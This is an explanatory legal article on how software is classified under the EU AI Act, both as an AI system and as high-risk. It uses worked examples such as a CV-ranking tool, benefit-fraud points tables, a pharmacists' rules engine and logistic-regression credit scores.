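# How the same system can be classified differently under the EU AI Act: AI or not, high-risk or not

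## What is being classified, and who decides?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act covers "AI systems", a term defined in Article 3(1), rather than all software, and most of its duties apply only to AI systems classed as "high-risk" under Article 6. How much of the law applies to a product therefore depends on whether it is an AI system and, if so, whether it is high-risk. The company behind the product decides both first. Authorities in any of the 27 member states where it is on sale may then check those decisions, and they may disagree with the company or with each other.

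*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the classification rules and postponed the high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026.

### One hiring tool, two decisions

Suppose a company in Ireland sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers in Ireland, Italy and Denmark buy it. An employer uploads a batch of CVs, the software gives each applicant a score, and a recruiter reads the list from the top. Under the Act, the company is the provider because it develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The employers are deployers because they use it in their professional work. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, including providers based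 outside the EU.

The provider must first decide whether the tool is an AI system, which depends mainly on whether the software infers from its input how to generate its outputs. A model that has learned from past hiring records which applicants tend to succeed would very probably qualify. A program that applies a recruiter's written rule, such as two points for a degree and one for each year of experience, might not. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that some automated decision-making systems fall outside the Act.

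If the tool is not an AI system, the Act imposes no requirements on it. Data protection law and employment discrimination law still apply, since neither depends on whether software counts as AI. The Act's registration and documentation duties apply only to AI systems, so the provider has nothing to file, and an authority may never learn that the provider considered whether the tool was an AI system and decided it was not.

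If the tool is an AI system, the provider checks whether it is high-risk under Article 6, which has two routes into that category. One covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside safety assessment under EU law. The other covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that perform only limited tasks, but never a system that profiles people, meaning one that processes personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person. Scoring applicants on their CVs very likely counts as profiling. The open question is therefore whether the tool is an AI system, because if it is, it is almost certainly high-risk.

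A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on sale, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation. The provider must also register in the EU's public database. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council shortened the required database entry but kept both duties.

An AI system outside the high-risk category still has to respect the Act's bans, one of which covers emotion recognition in the workplace. Its provider and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI, and a chatbot that interviews applicants must make clear that it is a machine. These are light duties next to the ones for high-risk systems. The provider of a high-risk hiring tool must:

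- manage risks throughout the system's life, and meet quality criteria for the data used in training and testing;
- write technical documentation and instructions, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight;
- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system, and complete a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements) before sale;
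- register the system, monitor it once it is in use, and report serious incidents.

Employers that use the tool have duties too. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants about its use. Public bodies and some other deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for that assessment.

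Article 99 sets the maximum fines. Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists three limits for companies: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, €15 million or 3%, and €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher. The highest limit applies to banned practices. The middle limit applies to breaches of the provider and deployer duties, so it would cover a provider that wrongly treated its hiring tool as exempt and skipped the high-risk requirements. The lowest applies to giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

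For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is whichever figure is lower. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended that rule, for the middle and lowest levels of fine, to "small mid-cap" companies. These have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. If the Irish provider has 300 employees and a turnover of €100 million, its ceiling for breaching a high-risk duty is 3% of turnover, or €3 million. With 800 employees and the same turnover, the ceiling would be €15 million, and a group with a turnover of €2 billion could face up to €60 million. Member states set their own penalty rules within these maximums and may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures, so the same breach can lawfully bring a larger fine in one country than in another.

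### Who makes the decisions

The provider classifies its own system, under the supervision of the authorities. It starts from the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider has written in the instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. This gives the provider considerable but not complete control over the classification. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission considers it insufficient to exclude high-risk uses in the terms of service if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. On that view, an Irish company that sold its software for general "document analysis", but with a demonstration video about shortlisting job candidates, would be selling a high-risk system.

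A deployer can also end up deciding the classification. If an employer buys a document-sorting tool that is not high-risk and sets it to rank applicants, the employer has changed the tool's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. The original supplier must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

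Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale and can order corrections, can also examine the classification. Every member state must have at least one. Under the Act's design, the hiring tool would fall under one in Ireland, one in Italy and one in Denmark, and each could examine its classification. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities, but Denmark had still not done so on 6 August 2026, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). That summer, the Future of Privacy Forum listed five countries, including Ireland and Italy, that had notified the Commission of a national contact point. Three more had notifications awaiting a final national decision.

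In some sectors an existing supervisor takes this role. For example, the national financial supervisor handles a bank's credit-scoring system, and the authority that already oversees medical devices handles the AI in them. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights do not classify systems under the Act, but they can obtain the documents they need through the market surveillance authority.

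Notified bodies are organisations that a state designates to assess products before sale, including certain regulated products that contain AI. The European Parliament and Council note that, among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require a notified body. The provider of the hiring tool therefore carries out the conformity assessment itself, and a mistaken classification can go unnoticed until an authority examines the system or someone complains.

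The AI Office, part of the European Commission, replaces the national authorities for some systems. Since the 2026 amendments, it has had sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can perform many kinds of task, such as a large language model) where the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. It also has sole charge of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The rule for in-house models has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border authorities, financial institutions and the administration of justice, but not for recruitment.

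The identity of the supervisor can depend on a technical and commercial choice that applicants never see. If the Irish company builds its ranking tool on its own general-purpose model, it answers to the AI Office. If it licenses a comparable model from an unrelated firm, it answers to the national authorities. In both cases, employers outside the provider's corporate group remain under national supervision. An Italian authority investigating an Italian employer may therefore have to judge whether the tool is high-risk while the AI Office makes its own judgement. The choice of model also affects penalties, because the AI Office can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those not on Article 99's list of middle-level breaches, and can add periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

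The Court of Justice of the European Union is the final interpreter of the Act. Companies can challenge the AI Office's decisions before the EU courts. Challenges to a national authority's decision begin in the national courts, which can refer questions of interpretation to the Court of Justice.

### Guidelines and dates

The Commission has written non-binding guidelines on whether a system counts as AI and whether it is high-risk. Courts and national authorities can reject the Commission's reading, though most authorities will probably start from it.

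The Commission published its guidelines on the definition of an AI system on 6 February 2025 and has since formally adopted them, but its guidelines on high-risk classification are still a draft. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the draft appeared on 19 May 2026, after an initial deadline of February 2026 had passed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page describes the draft as awaiting formal adoption, with a consultation open until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission has said that it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. There was no sign of adoption by early December, and Uuk's newsletter of 24 November does not mention it in its coverage of that month's meeting of the AI Board, where the member states coordinate. The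 Future of Privacy Forum gives a later deadline of 1 August 2027, but the amending regulation sets that date for guidance on how the Act fits with product safety law, and sets no new date for the classification guidelines.

The two questions also have different timetables. The definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025, as have the first bans. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the bans, the transparency rules and the AI literacy duty starts on 2 August 2026. An authority may therefore already need to decide whether a product is an AI system.

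The high-risk rules apply later, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the hiring tool and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were both late, and warned that without timely guidance and standards member states might interpret the rules differently. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports only one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, with the rest still in development. No provider can breach the high-risk duties until December 2027, so there are no enforcement decisions under Article 6 to study.

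Even then, the date of first sale will matter. If the Irish company lawfully sells the first copy of its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A competitor that launches a near-identical tool in January 2028 must comply at once. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

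### Why answers differ

Different answers about the hiring tool are not always a sign that somebody has made a mistake. They can have four causes.

Authorities may read the same rule differently. Suppose the Irish and Italian authorities both have the full technical file and agree on how the scoring works, but disagree on whether it counts as inference. Because the Act is a regulation, it applies directly and has the same meaning in every member state, so at least one authority has made a legal error. It may be unclear which one until the Court of Justice rules.

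Two authorities may classify a system differently because the facts or the stated purposes differ. If the provider sells a version in Italy that ranks job applicants and a version in Denmark that only books interview rooms, each version should be classified separately, and the results may lawfully differ. But if the product and its purpose are identical, and one authority has read only the manual while the other has also seen the sales presentation, the first is working from incomplete facts and its conclusion may be wrong.

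Some EU rules depend partly on national law. The ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026, makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, for instance for police work. The same system can therefore be lawful in one country and banned in another, even when both authorities apply the Act correctly. The recruitment entry in Annex III does not refer to national law, so differences in national law do not justify Ireland and Italy classifying the same hiring tool differently.

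Finally, classifications may differ because they are made under different statutes. South Korea regulates "high-impact AI", which it defines in its own way, so a tool could be high-impact there but not high-risk in the EU, or the reverse, and both classifications could be correct.

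## Where does the definition of an AI system allow two answers?

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system in one sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break that sentence into seven elements.

| Element | How the Commission reads it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software of any kind, even a quantum computer | Forms that people add up on paper |
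| Autonomy | Produces an output that no person controls or spells out exactly, even if a person types in the data | Tools that people operate entirely by hand |
| Adaptiveness | May go on learning after deployment, but need not | Nothing |
| Objectives | Pursues a goal that its developer coded or that shows in its behaviour | Almost nothing |
| Inference | Works out from its input how to generate outputs | Disputed |
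| Outputs | Gives results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Very little |
| Influence | Can affect physical or virtual surroundings through its outputs | Very little |

A system does not have to show every element of the definition all the time. For instance, it may infer only while its developers build it and then run unchanged for years.

In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada (2026) applied the definition's seven elements to a tool that estimates a patient's chance of rheumatic disease and found that six of them exclude very little. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, so almost any program that calculates something by itself seems to meet that element. It sets no threshold for influence either. In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a report on algorithms in the probation service, the Dutch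 Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie JenV) considered the influence element satisfied by software that predicts reoffending because the software's results appeared in the service's own records.

### Inference

The articles of the Act do not define the remaining term, inference. Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble, gives the word two meanings: the process of obtaining outputs, which happens mainly while a system is in use, and the capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data, which matters mainly while developers are building the system.

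If obtaining outputs were enough to make something an AI system, a calculator would qualify. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and cites the European Law Institute's 2024 warning that such a reading would vastly expand the Act's scope. The Commission therefore looks closely at the techniques developers used to build the system.

Recital 12 is least clear about rule-based software. It excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But the techniques it lists as enabling inference include both machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. The standard example of a knowledge-based approach is an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists, such as doctors, to new cases. People write those rules,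 so an expert system seems to be both excluded and included. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report pointed out this contradiction in February 2025.

The drafting history partly explains this. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) reports that the Commission's first draft of the Act listed AI techniques, including statistical and optimisation methods. Critics objected that the list would cover much conventional software. The Council, which represents the member states, then removed the list and described machine learning and logic-based approaches in recitals instead. The final recital keeps those two approaches and also excludes human-written rules, but it doesn't explain how the inclusion and the exclusion fit together.

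### What the Commission includes and excludes

In paragraph 39 of its guidelines, the Commission gives a broad list of logic- and knowledge-based techniques, including expert systems, knowledge bases, deductive engines and "search and optimisation methods". Such systems may work by sorting, searching, matching or chaining. The Commission's "prominent example" is the early expert system for medical diagnosis.

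In paragraphs 41 to 51, the Commission then describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition, even though some of them infer "in a narrow manner":

- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as machine-learning models that speed up a weather simulation;
- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database or drawing a sales dashboard;
- classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when the best one would take too long, as in a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores the positions;
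- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Some software fits both lists. The Commission includes sorting among the operations of a reasoning system in paragraph 39, but treats a database that sorts records as basic data processing in paragraph 46. The chess program uses a search method to evaluate possible moves, but the Commission gives it as an example of an excluded heuristic. In paragraph 55, the Commission also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the diagnostic expert systems in paragraph 39.

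These passages are compatible if expert systems and search methods count as AI only when they are complex enough. The word "certain" in paragraph 55 supports this reading, as does paragraph 59, where the Commission associates AI with complex relationships in data and gives "expert-defined rules" as one way of handling them. Data Protection Report reads the guidelines this way, with basic rules outside the definition and complex rules inside it, regardless of who wrote the rules. Linklaters, a law firm, concluded nearly the opposite from the same document. It says software that follows rules fixed in advance is not AI because it involves no learning, reasoning or modelling. A provider whose product contains 2,000 human-written rules could therefore get conflicting advice from two competent firms.

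The Commission's general reason for the exclusions is that these systems have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their ...". If adjusting output means changing after deployment, this reason conflicts with the Commission's own view that adaptiveness is optional. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify systems under the Act, cites this passage as an example of the remaining uncertainty. Its participants, who took part before the guidelines came out, often struggled to tell whether a system met the definition.

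### Could two authorities apply the exclusions alike?

The exclusions depend on how long a system has been in use, how well it performs, and what it changes when it adjusts itself.

The Commission treats established use "for many years" as a sign that optimisation software is basic data processing. It does not say how many years, or whether the method or the product has to be old. One authority might exclude a new product because its method dates from the 1970s, while another might not, because the product itself has no record of use. Age is also an unreliable test, since the Commission's own examples of AI include early diagnostic expert systems, which are decades old. Data Protection Report suggests that the Commission may consider age because the Act targets new technologies whose risks are not yet fully understood. But recital 12 refers only to "simpler traditional software" and contains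 no test of age.

The Commission excludes simple prediction systems, meaning those whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. As Villalobos-Quesada notes, the Commission gives no threshold and no way of measuring performance. Suppose a shop trains a program to forecast daily sales. In most months, such as June, the forecasts are wrong by 10% on average, and a simple average of past sales is wrong by 11%. In December the program is wrong by 12% and the simple average by 30%. An authority could call the program a simple prediction system if it tested it on June data, but AI if it used December data. The criterion also means that a poorly trained model may be outside the definition until somebody improves it.

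The self-adjustment criterion is easier to apply, at least in some cases. In paragraph 45, the Commission allows systems to be excluded if their adjustments improve computational performance rather than adjust their decision-making models "in an intelligent way". An authority could run the software with and without its learned component. If only the running time differs, the component improves only computational performance. Often, though, the answers will also differ slightly. In the Commission's weather example, machine-learning models approximate clouds and turbulence, which will usually change the forecast a little. The Commission does not say how large a change would amount to a different decision-making model, and "intelligent" is too vague to settle it.

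The legal reasoning behind the optimisation exclusion is also weak. The Commission writes that the excluded models have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. But Poretschkin and Naeven point out that, under recital 12, the capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing. The Commission's paragraph also mentions logistic regression, a common method in credit scoring, and its wording on this has caused a separate dispute.

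### A points table for benefit fraud

Suppose a city council uses software to score benefit claims with a table that its officials wrote. A claim gets three points if another claimant lives at the same address, two if the bank details have changed recently and one if the claimant has missed an appointment. The software adds up the points and sends any claim with five or more to an investigator.

The argument against calling this AI is that officials chose the questions, the points and the threshold, and the software only does the addition. Recital 12 excludes systems that use only rules defined by people, and the Commission excludes programs that follow fixed human instructions.

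The Dutch probation service uses three points tables, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, to assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. STATIC-99R has ten factors, including age and the number of previous convictions, and most add either no points or one point. A total of 1 or less means low risk, and 6 or more means high risk. Inspectie JenV concluded that the three tables do not infer, because people devised their scoring rules, and that the AI Act does not apply to them.

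The inspectorate reached the opposite conclusion about OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending that the probation service used more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. OxRec also adds and subtracts values for personal characteristics. In the score for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. But a statistical procedure set these values, using data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners, and the inspectorate regarded that as machine learning. The probation service argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not learn continuously. The inspectorate answered that an AI system does not have to be adaptive, and classified OxRec as a high-risk AI system.

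The case for calling the council's table AI depends on the word "solely" in recital 12, because data can influence rules that a person writes down. According to the inspectorate's own appendix, researchers built STATIC-99R and the older tables behind it by determining which factors were most closely associated with sexual reoffending and giving each a fixed number of points. Bijlsma and colleagues find the inspectorate's distinction unconvincing. In their view, the recital seems to exclude simple programs such as database filters, which work differently from a statistical risk table. They add that such tables might count as a knowledge-based approach, a possibility the inspectorate did not discuss.

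The two kinds of tool do not clearly differ in performance either. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, OxRec scored 0.68 in a Dutch validation study and STATIC-99R scored 0.74 in another. The studies covered different groups and offences, so the scores do not show which tool is better, but they give no reason to think the trained tool is more sophisticated in practice.

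The best answer for the council's table depends on where the points came from. If officials set them from their own experience, recital 12's exclusion fits well and the table is very probably not AI. If a contractor trained a model on past fraud cases, rounded its weights to whole numbers and typed them into the table, the rules came from data, and the case for calling it AI is strong. The finished software could be identical in both cases, so an authority that examined only the running program could not tell them apart. An authority that asked for the development records might classify them differently. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) warn in *What are AI systems?* that excluding rule-based systems could allow regulatory arbitrage, especially when the rules contain the results of statistical or machine-learning methods.

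### A rules engine that chains expert rules

Prescribing software might contain 400 rules written by hospital pharmacists. One rule infers poor kidney function from a blood test. Another lowers the dose of a certain drug for anyone with poor kidney function. The software applies the kidney rule, adds the result to the patient's data, and uses it to apply the dosage rule. It continues until it reaches a recommendation that nobody wrote in advance for that patient.

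Paragraph 39 describes this software closely, since it mentions expert systems, deductive engines and chaining. The Commission also refers to an international standard that defines inference as drawing conclusions from known premises and allows a premise to be a rule. Even the exclusion for basic data processing supports classifying the software as AI, because it covers fixed rules that operate without "logic-based inference". If human-written rules could never be AI, the recital's reference to knowledge-based approaches would cover little beyond techniques that learn their rules from examples.

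The argument against classifying the engine as AI is that the pharmacists defined every rule and the engine only carries them out. A programmer could rewrite all 400 rules as a series of if-then statements and get the same recommendation for every patient. Payroll and tax programs work like this, and few people would call them AI. If the engine counted as AI but the rewritten version did not, classification would depend on programming style, and if both counted, very little would remain of the exclusion for human-written rules.

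The wording of the recital and of paragraph 39 favours treating the prescribing engine as AI. A careful authority could still reject that conclusion, citing the phrase "defined solely by natural persons" and the Commission's reference to non-AI expert systems in medical devices. Smaller engines are harder to classify because the Commission sets no minimum number of rules or chained steps. Authorities that agree about the prescribing engine might still disagree about one with five rules and a single chained step.

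### A delivery-route optimiser

A van with 40 deliveries can make them in about 8 × 10<sup>47</sup> different orders, far too many for a computer to check one by one. Route-planning software therefore uses rules of thumb. A simple version, which does not learn from past deliveries, builds a route by always choosing the nearest remaining address, then swaps stops whenever a swap makes the route shorter.

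This is a heuristic in the Commission's sense. Like the chess program, it applies fixed procedures to look for a good solution and does not learn from data. Its methods are also well established, so an authority that considers the age of the methods would have a second reason to exclude the software from the definition.

But route planning is also a search and optimisation problem, and the Commission includes "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. The software has an explicit objective, the shortest route. Its developers chose the search procedure, but they did not specify the sequence it recommends for each set of addresses. If the phrase in paragraph 39 does not cover software like this, its scope is unclear.

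For the simple version, the exclusion is more persuasive because the Commission explains it in detail and gives a similar example, whereas it only mentions search methods in a list. The answer is less certain if the company adds a model trained on past trips to estimate how long each street takes at different times of day. An authority could treat this as a learned estimate feeding into an established method, a combination the Commission excludes in its physics example. Another could treat it as ordinary supervised learning, since the model learns from examples with known results, and call the whole product AI. Running the optimiser with and without the model would show whether the routes change, but not how much change is enough to make the product AI. Whether the optimiser is a safety component affects only its high-risk status.

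### The satellite bandwidth system

The Commission's satellite example is in some ways the hardest to defend. In it, machine learning predicts traffic on a communications network and helps distribute power and bandwidth. The Commission places this system outside the definition because, in its view, the software performs about as well as established methods, and its adjustments improve how the network functions without changing a decision model.

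For an actual satellite operator, that is a good argument, because the Commission has considered a nearly identical product and most national authorities would probably hesitate to contradict the Commission.

The Act itself supports the opposite answer. Recital 12 lists machine learning first among the techniques that enable inference, and the satellite system uses it to make predictions. Those predictions determine who gets bandwidth, a decision with physical effects. Moreover, in paragraph 55 the Commission treats as AI a system that estimates energy consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and consumer behaviour. Both systems learn from data to forecast demand. The Commission distinguishes them on the grounds that the energy system finds complex correlations while the satellite system does no better than older methods. That distinction again depends on measuring performance, which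 is an unsolved problem.

The Act does not exempt machine learning that performs only as well as older techniques, so the stronger legal argument is that the satellite system is AI. Disagreement is most likely over similar products that the Commission has not mentioned. If a company sells software that predicts demand for hospital beds and assigns the beds to wards, one authority could apply the satellite example by analogy, while another could limit that example to telecommunications and apply the Act's definition directly.

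### National guidance on rule-based software

Dutch government bodies have taken fairly clear positions on human-written rules. *Handreiking inventarisatie, identificatie en classificatie AI-systemen* (Van Ham, van Deijck et al., 2025), a guide for the Dutch central government, provides a decision tree for identifying AI systems, with inference as the main dividing line. It repeats the exclusion of systems based on rules set only by people, but leaves out the part of recital 12 that includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches. A civil servant who used only the guide would probably class the pharmacists' rules engine as ordinary software, but one who also read paragraph 39 might not. The guide does advise using it together with the Act, and warns that the interpretation is still unsettled.

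The Dutch government has not fully adopted the inspectorate's view of OxRec. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 12 February, the responsible state secretary announced that the probation service had paused the tool, mainly because of practical faults, including a mix-up between the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. The service would still examine whether the AI Act applied to its algorithms, and would follow the Act "if applicable". The inspectorate may not make the final decision in the Netherlands either. According to Bijlsma and colleagues, a draft Dutch law would make the data protection authority the market surveillance authority for high-risk uses. The data protection authority's chair has publicly given OxRec as an example of an AI system.

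In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, describes its web pages on the Act as non-binding guidance and leaves binding interpretation to the national courts and the Court of Justice. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Informatiebrochure over artificiële intelligentiesystemen en de AVG*, a brochure on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, gives companies its own definition of an AI system, with examples. Neither publication is a ruling on a particular points table, so neither is evidence that Germany or Belgium would disagree with the Dutch inspectorate. But authorities in those countries do not have to follow the inspectorate's reasoning, so a provider that relies on it in all three countries is taking a legal risk.

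### The case for a flexible definition

Some of the definition's vagueness is deliberate. Under Recital 12, the definition should provide legal certainty but also be flexible enough to accommodate rapid technical change. Critics of the Commission's first draft objected that a fixed list of techniques could miss future methods and take too long to update. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* presents the definition's adaptability to different kinds of system as an advantage. The Commission rejects exhaustive lists and wants each system assessed on its architecture and functions.

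Linklaters adds that the uncertainty may matter little in practice. The Act's heavy duties apply to a narrow set of uses, and these will often rely on technology sophisticated enough to clearly count as AI. This argument is persuasive for route planners, most of which would have few duties under the Act even if they were AI, but less so for points tables. These are simple, yet they can affect whether someone faces a fraud investigation or what a court hears about their risk of reoffending.

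Meinel and colleagues make a similar objection, citing COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, to show that technically simple software can have serious consequences. They would rather identify AI systems by "limited controllability" than by technical complexity. Bijlsma and colleagues argue that a broad reading of inference could turn the AI Act into a law on statistics, affecting everyday methods in education, finance and medicine. They also argue that a narrow reading would leave people without the Act's protection in criminal justice, where it lists risk assessment as high-risk. They do not choose between the two readings, and warn that interpretations may differ across 27 member states and many kinds of supervisor.

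Poretschkin and Naeven offer a more precise scale for software that learns from data. At level 0, people specify everything. At level 1, data set the numbers in a fixed formula, and at level 2 they also determine which of the developer's listed options are used. At level 3, data shape the structure itself, such as the branches of a decision tree, and at level 4 they also determine how the system represents its input, as in a large language model. On their analysis, level 0 is outside the definition, levels 3 and 4 are inside it, and levels 1 and 2 are arguable under the guidelines. If authorities adopted the scale, they could at least identify which level they disagreed about. The scale would not help with the pharmacists' rules engine, because it does not cover logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

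## Is a credit score built with logistic regression an AI system?

Logistic regression is a statistical method that lenders have used for decades to estimate whether a borrower will repay. The European Commission names it in its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, in a sentence that can be read two ways. The difference matters because Annex III covers the evaluation of individuals' creditworthiness. If a bank's score is an AI system, it will usually be high-risk and subject to the full provider duties from 2 December 2027; otherwise, none of those duties will apply. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that Isaca, an association of IT auditors, is already urging lenders to test their scoring for bias, because retraining a model takes months.

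### From loan records to a score

Logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome that either happens or does not, such as a default. It multiplies each of the applicant's characteristics by a weight and adds up the results to get a number, z. It then turns z into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A large negative z gives a probability near 0, a z of 0 gives 0.5, and a large positive z gives a probability near 1.

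Suppose a bank uses z = −2 + 1.1 × missed payments − 0.2 × years in current job. An applicant with two missed payments and three years in the job has z = −2 + 2.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which gives p ≈ 0.40. With only one missed payment, z would be −1.5 and p about 0.18. If the bank refuses everyone with p above 0.30, it refuses this applicant but would have approved the loan with one missed payment.

The bank's analysts chose the two characteristics and the form of the equation, but software estimated the three weights from records of past loans. For each set of weights it tried, the software calculated the probability the formula gave to each borrower's actual outcome and multiplied those probabilities together. It kept changing the weights until the product stopped rising. This process, called maximum likelihood estimation, normally takes place during development, and the weights then stay fixed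 until the bank estimates them again.

A scorecard is the same formula in more convenient units. If the bank wants every 20 extra points to mean half the odds of default, it multiplies each weight by about 28.9. Each missed payment then subtracts 32 points and each year in the job adds 6. A clerk could add up the total on paper.

### Origin or operation

Suppose an experienced loan officer writes down the same formula, with the same three numbers, without consulting any data. For any given applicant, both versions produce the same probability.

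How a credit score runs is a poor guide to whether it is an AI system. There is an argument for treating the two versions alike, because applicants notice no difference and identical programs should carry identical duties. The European Commission lends this some support by asking authorities to look at a system's "specific architecture and functionality". But in use, both versions only multiply, add and apply a fixed curve, and a neural network with fixed weights also does little more than arithmetic when it scores an applicant. An authority that looked only at the running program would therefore struggle to explain why the network is AI and the formula is not.

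The Commission puts more emphasis on where the weights came from. In paragraphs 28 to 31 of its guidelines, it reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to the building phase. Software that fits the weights to loan records marked "repaid" or "defaulted" is learning from examples with known results. This is supervised learning, one of the techniques the Commission lists as AI. The loan officer's version follows rules that a person defined, and recital 12 excludes such systems.

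Classifying a score by its origin also fits the purpose of the high-risk duties. A trained score can reproduce patterns in past lending that nobody at the bank intended or noticed, and the Act's quality criteria for training data address this. Those criteria can't be applied to a loan officer, who may also be prejudiced but has no training data to check.

The strongest argument against calling the trained score an AI system is that people largely designed it. The analysts fixed the structure and the data supplied only three numbers, which puts the score at level 1 on Poretschkin and Naeven's scale, one of the two levels they consider arguable. But Recital 12 excludes rules defined "solely" by people. On that wording, the loan officer's score is not an AI system but the trained score is, unless the Commission has a separate reason for excluding regression.

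### Two readings of paragraph 42

Paragraph 42 of the guidelines may contain that reason. There the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation and systems that speed up or approximate older "optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods".

On the broad reading, regression is an example of the excluded software, so the bank's credit score is not AI. On the narrow reading, regression is an example of the older method that the excluded software improves. The definition would then exclude a tool that finds the weights for ten million loans in a tenth of the usual time, but it would still cover the credit score.

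The grammar favours the narrow reading, because the mention of regression directly follows "optimisation methods", and so does the heading, "Systems for improving mathematical optimization". The Commission's examples all concern machine learning that helps with some other calculation, such as a weather simulation. A finished credit score predicts whether a person will pay and does not help to optimise anything.

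The next two sentences of the paragraph favour the broad reading. The Commission writes that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and the regressions are the only things it has mentioned so far that could naturally be called models. Its test of many years' use also fits logistic regression much better than recent machine-learning accelerators.

Law firms are similarly divided. Data Protection Report's *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025) interpreted the Commission as suggesting that regression methods themselves could be out of scope, while Reed Smith paraphrased the exclusion as covering systems designed to improve or accelerate those methods.

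The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argued for the narrow reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the day after the guidelines appeared. The group relies on the self-adjustment criterion in paragraph 45. It argues that using regression to decide who qualifies for a public benefit involves adjusting a decision-making model, not just improving computational performance. This is persuasive if "adjustments" include estimating weights during development. It is weaker if the word means only changes a system makes to itself in use, since most scorecards make none.

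The group also cites recital 12, under which inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". Any one of the three is enough, and fitting a regression is modelling in the ordinary sense.

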